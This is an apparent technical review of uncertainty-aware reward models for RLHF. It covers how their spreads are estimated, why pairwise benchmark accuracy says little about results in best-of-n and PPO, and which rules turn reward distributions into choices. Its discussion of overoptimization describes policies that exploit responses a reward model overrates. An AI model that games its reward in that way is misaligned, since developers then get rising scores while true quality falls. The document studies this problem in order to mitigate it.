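# Evaluating Uncertainty-Aware Reward Models by the Decisions They Support

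## Reward distributions and what pairwise accuracy leaves untested

A reward model scores responses to prompts, and developers train it to stand in for human judgement. It is usually a language model whose final layer outputs a score instead of the next word. Developers need one because much of what people ask of a chatbot has no answer key. A program can check a sum or run a unit test, but only people can judge whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone, and they cannot read every response that a language model produces in training. So people judge a sample, and the reward model learns from it to score the rest.

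An ordinary reward model outputs one number per response. An uncertainty-aware reward model outputs a distribution, a spread or an interval for each score, which should show how much to trust the score. A model can rank responses correctly and still give useless uncertainty estimates, and the usual benchmarks measure only the ranking.

### From comparisons to scores

Most training data for reward models consists of comparisons: a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response that a rater preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects such labels to scores. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

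$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 0.4 gives about 0.60, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. Training makes the observed labels more likely under the reward model by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(y^+) - r(y^-))$, where $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ is the other one.

The loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it. The labels also carry little information about the size of a gap. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, notes that this kind of training can penalize a good response that narrowly lost to a better one just as it penalizes a terrible response. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) questions whether any true numerical reward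 exists beyond the order when rewards can be accessed only through comparisons. If so, a reported spread of 0.2 is in units that nobody has observed.

Developers put the scores to work in two main ways. In best-of-n they draw n responses to a prompt and keep the one that scores highest, leaving the language model itself unchanged. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) they change the language model. Seen as a rule that gives a probability to each response to a prompt, the language model is a policy, $\pi$, and training looks for the policy that maximizes

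$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, called the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement. As Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) recall in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, the best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor for a response that scores 2.0 is about 2.2 times the factor for one that scores 1.6. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is about 55 times as large, so a scoring error of 0.4 that did modest damage at $\beta = 0.5$ now dominates the outcome.

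Best-of-n and RLHF both search for high scores, so they find responses that the reward model overrates as well as good ones. Overoptimization occurs when the search goes so far that true quality falls while the score rises. (True quality here means whatever the reward model should predict, as a verifier, people or a stronger model would measure it in a test.) Hahami and colleagues give the usual remedy, which is to lower the reward where the reward model is uncertain, but they add that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model provides no measure of that uncertainty. The probability of 0.60 in the example above describes how often raters would choose one response over the other if the two scores were right, and it doesn't indicate whether they are.

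### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the judgements themselves, such as disagreement between raters, and more data does not remove it. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models from ETH Zurich, gives the standard way to split one into the other. For a label $Y$ (1 if the rater prefers response A, 0 otherwise) and model parameters $\theta$,

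$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \theta]) + \mathbb{E}_\theta[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid \theta)],$$

where the first term on the right is epistemic and the second aleatoric.

Suppose a developer trains four copies of a reward model on different samples of the data and runs them on two pairs of responses. For the first pair, all four copies predict a 0.5 chance that a rater prefers response A. For the second, two copies predict 0.9 and two predict 0.1. Both pairs have an average prediction of 0.5 and a total variance of 0.25. For the first pair, all of the variance is aleatoric. For the second, 0.16 is epistemic (each copy's prediction is 0.4 from the average) and 0.09 is aleatoric (0.9 times 0.1). More labels should bring the copies' predictions closer together on the second pair, but on the first they would only confirm that raters split evenly.

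The split depends on what one assumes about raters. *RewardUQ* assumes that each response has one fixed reward and that only the rater's choice between responses is random, so any uncertainty about the reward is epistemic by definition. Other designs treat the reward as random because different people value the same response differently.

Raters differ. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) examined repeated ratings of the same responses in the HelpSteer2 dataset. On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, 43% of responses received ratings at least two points apart, and 24% received both low and high ratings. In MultiPref, where several raters compare the same two responses, raters preferred opposite responses overall in 46% of examples. Agreement was much higher on harmlessness, with fully consistent labels in 87% of examples.

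When uncertainty is epistemic, a developer can reduce it by collecting more labels, and caution guards against overrated responses. Caution about aleatoric uncertainty steers away from responses that divide people, which does not always serve users well. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If mentioning the grant is worth −0.1 to 80% of users and 2.0 to the other 20%, and leaving it out is worth 0, the mean value of doing so is 0.32, which favours mentioning it. The standard deviation is 0.84, so the mean minus one standard deviation is −0.52, which favours leaving it out. More labels would not change this result, because the spread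 comes from differences among users rather than a shortage of data.

### What goes into each design and what comes out

*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, makes the usual distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, represented by the variance of a predicted reward distribution, and epistemic uncertainty, represented by a Bayesian model's range of plausible weights. Most designs represent only one of the two.

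A mean-and-variance head takes the language model's internal representation of a prompt and response and outputs two numbers, which define a bell curve of possible rewards. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one on preference pairs alone, with the loss

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

when raters prefer A, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and spreads. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, used ratings of separate attributes such as helpfulness and coherence, with one curve for each attribute. The spread is aleatoric in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues are explicit that theirs reflects hidden context, meaning anything that influenced the rater but is missing from the model's input, and that it need not vanish even with unlimited data.

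A categorical head takes the same input and outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of evenly spaced reward values. Its uncertainty is also aleatoric, but unlike a single bell curve, it can represent two groups of raters with a gap between them. Wang and colleagues point out that the spacing of the values limits the resolution.

Quantile models predict a list of cut-points, which are the rewards below which 10% of judgements should fall, then 20%, and so on. In Dorka's version, a separate linear layer on top of a frozen language model predicts each cut-point for each attribute, using absolute ratings as training data. For the 10% cut-point, guessing one unit too high is penalised nine times as heavily as guessing one unit too low, which pushes the prediction down to where a tenth of the ratings lie below it. A second small network takes only the prompt as input and weights the attributes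 to combine them into one distribution. Dorka presents the result as a model of aleatoric uncertainty. Wang and colleagues object that such models have unstable tails and are prone to crossing, where a higher cut-point comes out below a lower one.

The paper's own alternative, the diffusion reward model, uses a small network to turn random noise into a reward step by step, given a representation of the prompt and response. Repeating this produces a set of sampled rewards (32 in the experiments) whose distribution has no fixed shape, and a user can compute a mean, a spread or a quantile from them. The main version is trained on ratings, so its samples should reflect disagreement among raters, and to a degree they do. The samples formed several separate peaks for 38% of responses whose ratings lay within a point of each other, compared with 63% of responses that received both low and high ratings.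 However, the 38% figure means that the model often produced separate peaks where raters largely agreed.

Ensembles estimate epistemic uncertainty by scoring the same prompt and response with several reward models, or with several heads or adapters on a shared language model, and computing the mean and standard deviation of the scores. The standard deviation can mislead because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change when a constant is added to all of a member's scores. If one member gives two responses 2.0 and 1.6 and another gives them 7.0 and 6.6, the members agree exactly about the comparison, yet the standard deviation for the first response is 3.5. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a penalty that keeps every member's scores centred on zero, and describes this as a step that practitioners often overlook. Variance estimates from small ensembles are also imprecise. Hahami and colleagues put the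 relative error at about 71% for five members. And if all members make the same error on a response (a shared error), the spread stays small.

Dropout imitates an ensemble with one network by switching off random parts of it at each run. The variant in *RewardUQ* also takes a prompt and response as input, but the score comes from a policy fine-tuned directly on preference pairs. The reward is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between that policy's probability for the response and the reference policy's. Several runs with different parts switched off give a mean and a standard deviation, which represent epistemic uncertainty.

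A Bayesian head treats its weights as uncertain. The score is a weighted sum $\theta^\top z$ of the features $z$ that the language model computes for a prompt and response. A Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the best weights, which is narrower for weights that the data determine more precisely. The output is a mean score and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$, where $H$ is built by summing over the feature differences in the training pairs. The standard deviation is large when a response's features vary in ways that the training pairs hardly covered, so it measures mostly epistemic uncertainty. It covers only the last layer, though, and doesn't account for anything the features miss. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies the same approximation deeper in the network, to small trainable adapters on frozen weights.

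Some designs fit the division less neatly. Lou and colleagues also built an ensemble of three mean-and-variance models, in which each model's variance represents aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement between models represents epistemic uncertainty. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) attach the uncertainty to the comparison instead of to either response. Their model takes a prompt, a response and some example comparisons, and outputs a utility and a confidence score. For two responses, the utilities give the Bradley-Terry probability, and the confidence scores determine how tightly a distribution concentrates around it. At a probability of 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.28 with a concentration of 2 and 0.11 with a concentration of 20. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) compares its quantile model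 with conformal methods that set the width of an interval by how often it should contain the right answer and do not separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

### Why pairwise accuracy cannot test the spread

Pairwise accuracy is the share of labelled response pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher. RewardBench, a widely used benchmark with 2,985 prompts and response pairs, applies this rule to reward models that output scores. *RMGAP* (2026) adds a stricter version in which the preferred response must outscore every alternative. Both measures use only the scores, so replacing the spreads of the reward distributions with random numbers would not change the accuracy.

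Two models that assign the same mean rewards can still lead to opposite choices. Suppose models A and B both give response 1 a mean of 2.0 and response 2 a mean of 1.6, and a cautious user chooses by the lower-bound score, which is the mean reward minus a chosen multiple of its spread (here, one).

| Model | Response | Mean | Spread | Mean minus one spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
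| A | 2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| B | 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

The user picks response 1 under model A, where it scores 1.8 against 1.4 for response 2, but picks response 2 under model B, where it scores 1.4 against 0.5 for response 1. Judged by a benchmark label for this pair, either both models would be correct or both would be incorrect.

Which model serves the user better depends on the responses' true qualities, which are not in the table. Regret is the true quality lost by a choice, compared with the best option available. If the true qualities are 2.0 and 1.6, the choice under B has a regret of 0.4. If response 1 is instead a padded answer that the reward model overrates, with a true quality of 0.3, the choice under A has a regret of 1.3 and the choice under B has none.

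If the means are accurate, response 1 is better on average whatever its spread, and choosing response 2 loses 0.4 on average. The cautious choice, response 2, makes sense if a bad response does more harm than an equally good one does good, or if the means are too high specifically where the spread is wide. Overoptimization is a reason to expect inflated means among the responses a search selects, but one has to measure whether a given model's spread is wide for those responses.

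Accuracy stays unmoved even where the spread enters the predicted preference itself. Put the two models through the formula for the mean-and-variance head, and A gives response 1 a 92% chance of winning the comparison, B only 60%. Both figures lie above one half, because the sign of the difference in means settles that, so both count as the same prediction. A system that defers to a person whenever the chance is below 75% would answer by itself under A and ask for help under B. (A score that rewards good probabilities would tell the models apart, which is where calibration comes in: the agreement between stated probabilities or intervals and how often they prove right.)

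Lou and colleagues trained their mean-and-variance head with two different losses, and the more accurate version came from the loss that gives the model no reason to keep a spread that reflects rater disagreement. One loss is maximum likelihood, which fits the bell curve to the ratings and so penalizes a spread that is far too narrow or far too wide. The other draws a score at random from the curve and penalizes its squared distance from the rating $R$. For a curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the expected penalty is $(\mu - R)^2 + s^2$, which is smallest at $s = 0$ however much raters disagree. Their single pass through the training data may not bring $s$ to zero, but the loss pushes it that way. Starting from two different base models, the squared-penalty version scored 92.9 and 89.9 on RewardBench and the likelihood version scored 91.7 and 87.6, with an ordinary single-number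 head in between. The squared-penalty version may well be better for ranking responses by their mean, but its benchmark score is not evidence about its uncertainty.

Siththaranjan and colleagues report the reverse case, in which using the spread has an effect that headline accuracy does not measure. They trained a categorical model on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then scored responses first by the ordinary reward and then by a very low quantile of the distribution. Accuracy on the helpfulness test was 66.2% with both methods. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, the model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 32.1% of the time with the ordinary reward and 13.4% with the low quantile.

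### Judging uncertainty by use

If accuracy cannot grade a spread, something else has to, and the approach here is to grade it by its consequences: uncertainty is worth what it adds to decisions. For a reward model with a given set of means, the quantity to estimate is

$$\text{value of the spread} = \mathbb{E}[q(\text{choice from mean and spread})] - \mathbb{E}[q(\text{choice from mean alone})],$$

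where $q$ is true quality. Holding the means fixed matters. A distributional model may beat an ordinary one simply because its means are better, and that would be a reason to use the model while ignoring its spread. How well accuracy predicts results in use is a separate empirical matter, and it concerns the means.

Under this definition, a spread can be well calibrated and still not help with a decision. A model that reports the same spread for every response may be perfectly calibrated on average, but its spread is useless for choosing between responses, because subtracting a constant from every score never changes which one is highest. Conversely, spreads that are all three times too wide make poor intervals but still rank cases correctly from most to least doubtful.

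*RewardUQ* deliberately tests uncertainty in isolation and leaves out performance in reinforcement learning, because training a policy brings in many other influences and end-to-end experiments are expensive. This is a reasonable first step, since it is hard to tell whether the spread, the penalty or the optimizer caused the problem when a trained policy turns out badly. These reasons apply much less to best-of-n, which involves no training and lets an evaluator rescore the same stored responses under each rule. *RewardUQ* also acknowledges that its ranking score, which combines accuracy with confidence, may not capture everything that matters in use.

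There are three kinds of decisions to test. One is selecting a response from n candidates for a prompt. The test is whether a choice that accounts for the spread has higher true quality than the candidate with the highest mean. For the spread to help, it has to differ between responses to the same prompt, and in the right direction.

Reward models are also used to choose which of several finished policies to deploy, or to provide the training signal in RLHF. Errors accumulate over many prompts, and a policy in training can move towards responses unlike any that the reward model learned from. A spread that works well on ordinary responses may fail on these.

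In the last family, the system can abstain from judging, defer the case to a person or a stronger model, or stop drawing responses when another draw no longer seems worthwhile. Abstaining and deferring depend largely on comparisons between prompts. A spread that is the same for all sixteen responses to a prompt is useless for choosing among them, but if it is wide on the prompts where the reward model tends to choose badly, the system can still use it to decide which choices to defer.

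## How well pairwise accuracy predicts results in use

Pairwise accuracy does not account for the spread, but it might still predict how well a reward model's point scores work in practice. Developers assume it does when they pick a reward model from the top of a leaderboard. To test this assumption, researchers score a set of reward models on a benchmark, put the same models to use, and correlate the two sets of results. They mostly report a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the two sets follow a straight-line relationship, or a Spearman correlation, which compares only how the two sets rank the models. Both correlations range from −1 to 1.

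### Picking the best of n responses

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these tests in *RewardBench 2*. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. On most prompts, the reward model has to score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing gives 25% accuracy, compared with 50% on a pairwise test. To test reward models in use, they had the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 responses to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, which cover mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then picked one response per prompt. The models' RewardBench 2 scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with their average results on the seven other benchmarks.

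Two features of the design help to produce such a high figure. First, a fairly weak language model wrote the responses. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger ones, but more of the 16 responses were then correct, which left the reward models less to distinguish. Second, the reward models varied widely in quality, and almost any test can separate a terrible model from a good one. Malik and colleagues list individual scores for 17 reward models, of which 14 fall between 49.8 and 72.9 on the benchmark. Across those 14, the correlation with best-of-16 results works out at 0.66, which is the more relevant figure for a developer choosing between two decent reward models.

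An earlier experiment with artificial reward models found a similar link. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models and flipped a different share of the training labels for each. Every model then took a turn as the standard of true quality while the other nine served as imperfect stand-ins, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair they measured the share of the achievable gain that the stand-in delivered,

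$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{stand-in}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{standard}}) - J(\pi_0)},$$

where $J$ is average true quality, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the other two policies come from optimizing against the stand-in and against the standard itself. The Spearman correlation between this share and accuracy on RewardBench prompts was 0.75 for best-of-n. (The 90 pairs come from only ten models, so they are far from 90 independent observations.)

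Accuracy predicted results much better when the test prompts matched the task. The correlation with best-of-n results on mathematics was 0.61 for accuracy on mathematics prompts and 0.29 for accuracy on chat prompts. Wen and colleagues also found that accuracy predicts better when the test has more responses per prompt, even with the same annotation budget. Later results from Malik and colleagues fit the first finding, since accuracy on their mathematics questions predicted best-of-16 results in mathematics and coding especially well.

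### Training a policy

Pairwise accuracy predicts results less well when the reward model is used to train a policy. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the Spearman correlation fell to 0.61 with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Policies trained on equally accurate reward models could perform quite differently.

Malik and colleagues found a weaker link between reward model accuracy and results in use. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO using each of 17 reward models and averaged the scores over nine tasks. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on these tasks.

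| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Same lineage, deliberately bad (flipped labels) | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Same lineage, different training prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
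| Different lineage (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored highest on the benchmark and in best-of-16 sampling, but PPO training with them barely improved the starting policy, Tulu. Llama Instruct and Tulu share a base model and differ only in their later training, so even a small mismatch between reward model and policy was enough to hurt training. Among the nine well-matched reward models, benchmark scores varied by 19 points but results after PPO varied by only 1.2 points, with no clear relationship between the two.

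In these scores, the Pearson correlation between benchmark and PPO result is 0.72 across all 17 models, but −0.72 without the three deliberately bad ones. Accuracy was useful for identifying reward models that nobody should use, but among the rest, picking the highest scorer would have led to the worst policy after training. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a top-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the finished model.

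*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a reversal of this kind. The team trained language models with different reward models and compared the language models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the responses of two anonymous models. Among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse Arena results. The team then built a better benchmark, with 16,038 human preference pairs and 2,555 prompts that each have 32 responses and a program to check correctness. The later PPO experiment suggests that better questions do not solve the problem, because the three Llama-based reward models also had the highest scores of all 17 on the correctness part of this benchmark.

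*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives only weak evidence for the strong link it claims between pairwise accuracy and results in use. It contains 2,830 pairs in which both responses are of good general quality but only one meets the needs of a particular user. The paper compares accuracy on these pairs with results in use for six reward models, used with a language model of half a billion parameters. A larger language model graded the outputs against each user's requirements. The Spearman correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, far below the 0.89 or so needed for significance at the 5% level with six models. The least accurate reward model came second in both uses.

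Ma and colleagues nevertheless describe the correlation as strong, citing scores of 0.92 and 0.93 on NDCG, a measure of ranking quality that gives most weight to the top places. Their benchmark put the right model first, but under their formula, a ranking that did so would still score about 0.90 with the other five models in reverse order. The narrow confidence intervals they report are for each model's accuracy over roughly a thousand pairs and don't account for having only six models. Their benchmark still predicted results better than two older sets of personalized comparisons, whose Spearman correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14.

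### Agreement across prompts and choices within one

Some developers check a scorer by correlating its scores with reference labels across all prompts at once. This correlation can be high even if the scorer ranks the worse response higher on every prompt. Suppose the two responses to an easy prompt have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the two responses to a hard prompt have 0.3 and 0.2. A scorer gives them 0.8 and 0.9, then 0.2 and 0.3. The correlation over the four responses is 0.95 because both responses to the easy prompt score higher than both responses to the hard one, but the scorer ranks the worse response higher on both prompts.

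Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four responses each. A single judge, GPT-5, graded each response from 0 to 100. (A judge is a general language model with a grading prompt, not a trained reward model, though developers use it for the same choices.) The correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 overall, and 0.27 after each prompt's average was subtracted from both sets. Differences between prompts, which best-of-n does not use, accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores.

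Landesberg reports recovery, which is the judge's gain over a random pick divided by the gain of a perfect pick. The judge's recovery was 21%. If random picks had an average quality of 0.74 and the best responses averaged 0.90, a judge with 21% recovery would pick responses averaging about 0.77. The judge picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, against 25% by chance.

Recalibrating the scores doesn't help with this. Landesberg fitted a rising curve from judge scores to reference scores for each of five judges, which raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged. A rising curve keeps the responses in the same order, so the same response still scores highest.

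Pairwise accuracy avoids the simplest version of this error because it compares responses to the same prompt, but the mix of pairs can still inflate it. When GPT-5 gave two responses different scores, it agreed with the reference on 67.6% of pairs. Adding a deliberately bad response to each set raised agreement to 88.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at telling similar responses apart. The 67.6% figure also excludes ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores and tied two thirds of the pairs. If a tie counts as half right, agreement on the similar responses drops to 55.2%.

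Trained reward models output finer-grained scores and should rarely tie, so part of the loss is probably specific to judges. The gap also varied a lot between judges. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, five judges had within-prompt correlations from 0.23 to 0.70 and recovery from 19% to 69%. Recovery was mostly higher for judges with higher within-prompt correlations. The reference scores are only a stand-in for true quality. The main test also draws its four responses from different models and instructions, whereas a developer usually samples one model repeatedly. A pilot that sampled one model repeatedly gave an overall correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 2.2%, but it had only 24 prompts.

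### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. The policy generates several responses to a prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely, in proportion to their distance from the average. If all the likely responses have nearly the same reward, the policy hardly changes.

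The quantity that matters is the reward variance,

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big],$$

which is half the average squared gap between two responses that the policy might write to the same prompt. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise true quality by a fixed amount is at least of the order of the average reward variance to the power −1/3. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write three responses. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and another scores them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Both have the same accuracy, but the first has 1,600 times less variance, and if this holds across prompts its minimum training time is about 12 times as long, other things being equal.

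Razin and colleagues tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using another reward model as a stand-in for true quality. Five trained reward models each ordered between 59% and 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly. The researchers also made a perfectly accurate reward model with small gaps between rewards by squeezing the true rewards together without changing their order. Training on it raised true quality much more slowly than training on the less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect models raised true quality more than training on the true reward.

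After one pass, reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality, while accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The reported rank correlations imply that these figures cover six reward models, and the squeezed one is much of the reason the correlation for accuracy is negative. In a second experiment, the public reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but because it was inaccurate, this rise did not carry over to true quality. When training on an imperfect reward model went on long enough, true quality levelled off early and sometimes fell.

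Reward variance depends on which responses the policy tends to write, so a reward model can suit one policy and not another. Razin and colleagues prove this for a simplified policy and observe it with public reward models. This dependence might explain the lineage effect in the PPO experiment by Malik and colleagues. But we can't tell from final scores whether a policy that barely improves is learning too slowly or learning the wrong things.

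Reward variance is different from uncertainty about a single response. It measures how far apart the scores of different responses are, so it can be computed even for an ordinary reward model that gives one number per response. A reported spread measures the model's uncertainty about one of those scores. If a model gives every response a mean of 1.0 and a spread of 1.5, its reward variance is zero but its reported uncertainty is large. A model that gives two responses means of 0 and 3, each with a spread of 0.1, has large reward variance and little reported uncertainty.

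When a developer trains on the lower-bound score, the uncertainty estimates also change the reward gaps between responses. If two responses have means of 2.0 and 1.6 and spreads of 0.9 and 0.5, subtracting one spread from each mean leaves both at 1.1, and the policy learns nothing from comparing them. The lower-bound score can therefore slow training simply by shrinking the gaps, and in a short run this might look like protection against overoptimization.

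### What accuracy is good for, and where spreads come in

Accuracy is a useful first filter for reward models that output point scores. Malik and colleagues' benchmark takes about eight minutes to run on a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model, and it reliably identifies bad ones. For best-of-n, accuracy is a reasonable basis for a shortlist if the test prompts resemble the task and the test responses are as hard to tell apart as those in use. For training, low accuracy can rule out a reward model, but high accuracy means little unless the reward model also suits the policy.

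This evidence does not cover the spreads that models report, because nearly all of it comes from models that output a single score or were tested only on their single scores. Two of the models introduced earlier, Dorka's quantile model and the mean-and-variance model of Lou and colleagues, score 76.7 and 73.9 on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Neither these figures nor the best-of-16 picks depend on the spreads.

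Two of the studies come closer to the question. Frick and colleagues include a Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, among their measures of overconfidence. However, they calculate it from how confidently a reward model ranks 20 language models, not from the spread of scores for a single response. Landesberg tested whether uncertainty can identify the prompts where it is worth consulting the reference instead of the judge. The gap between the judge's scores was a poor guide. The width of a confidence interval, or disagreement between repeated judgements, had a correlation of about 0.26 with the benefit of consulting the reference and captured 26% of the gain from perfect targeting. Even so, Landesberg considers picking prompts at random a strong baseline when little is at stake.

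## Choosing a rule that turns a reward distribution into a decision

Choosing between responses requires a rule that turns each response's reward distribution into one number, so a downstream test always evaluates the reward model and the rule together. The same reward model can do well with one rule and badly with another. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of five reward models on comparisons after flipping a quarter of the labels. They saw overoptimization when they ran best-of-n on the average of the five scores, but not when they ran it on the lowest score or on the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

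A cautious rule isn't always the best choice. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found only small differences between rules, with the plain average usually the best or close to it and the minimum worse overall. So an evaluator who finds that a model's uncertainty doesn't help has shown this only for the rule they tested, and another rule might have made better use of the same distributions.

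### Seven rules applied to a disputed response

Suppose an ensemble of ten reward models scores two responses to the same prompt. Eight models give the first response 3 and two give it −3, so its mean score $\mu$ is 1.8 and its standard deviation $\sigma$ is 2.4. All ten give the second response 1.5, so its standard deviation is 0.

| Rule | Formula | Setting | Disputed response | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
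| Mean | $\mu = \mathbb{E}[r]$ | none | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Lower-bound score | $\mu - k\sigma$ | $k = 1$ | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| Mean minus a multiple of the variance | $\mu - \lambda\sigma^2$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | −1.1 | 1.5 |
| Lower quantile | $Q_\alpha = \min\{z : P(r \le z) \ge \alpha\}$ | $\alpha = 10\%$ | −3 | 1.5 |
| CVaR | $\max_\eta \{\eta - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}[(\eta - r)_+]\}$ | $\alpha = 20\%$ | −3 | 1.5 |
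| Exponential utility | $\mathbb{E}[-e^{-ar}]$ | $a = 1$ | −4.1 | −0.2 |
| Ensemble minimum | $\min_i r_i$ | none | −3 | 1.5 |

Only the mean selects the disputed response. The means differ by just 0.3, so the lower-bound score reverses the choice for any $k$ above 0.125.

In *Policy Learning with Confidence*, Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025) choose among public programmes whose benefits researchers have estimated with different precision. They set $k$ so that the lower bounds for all the options hold at once with a stated probability. For 16 independent estimates with bell-shaped errors and a probability of 95%, $k$ is about 2.7, compared with 1.6 for a single estimate. The decision maker can then report a minimum value for the chosen option with 95% confidence, but this choice of $k$ is not designed to give the highest average value.

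Unlike a penalty on the standard deviation, a penalty on the variance grows with the square of the spread. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the value that Coste and colleagues found best for best-of-n, a response with a standard deviation of 0.2 loses 0.02 and one with a standard deviation of 2 loses 2. The right $\lambda$ also depends on the units of the reward. Doubling every reward doubles the standard deviation but quadruples the variance, so a developer can't reuse a value of $\lambda$ with another reward model without checking the scale.

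The lower quantile can jump when $\alpha$ changes slightly. For the disputed response, it is −3 at 10% but 3 at 25%, because the two low scores make up only a fifth of the ensemble. A small change in $\alpha$ around 20% therefore moves the response from far worse than its rival to far better.

CVaR (conditional value at risk) changes more smoothly because it averages over the whole of the worst fraction. At 25%, that fraction consists of the two low scores and half of one high score, which average −1.8. The formula in the table gives the same answer with $\eta = 3$. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for training, but also defines CVaR more simply as the average of all outcomes at or below the quantile. The two definitions agree for a continuous distribution but can differ for ten separate scores. Here the 25% quantile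 is 3 and no score is above 3, so the simpler definition would average all ten scores and return the plain mean, 1.8.

The meaning of CVaR also depends on which distribution it summarizes. Liu and colleagues apply it to the responses that a policy might write to a prompt, each with a single reward. In the table, CVaR covers the possible rewards of one response. The worst tenth of a policy's responses can have low rewards even if the reward model is certain about each reward.

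Exponential utility, which Dorka uses, weights low rewards much more heavily than high ones. The ensemble minimum has no parameter to tune, but it becomes more conservative as the ensemble grows. If the members' scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is about 1.5 below.

If the reward distribution is normal, several of these rules score a response by its mean reward minus $k$ standard deviations. The 10% quantile uses $k = 1.28$, and the 10% CVaR uses $k = 1.75$. An evaluator who tries a lower-bound score, a quantile and CVaR on a mean-and-variance head is therefore trying three values of $k$.

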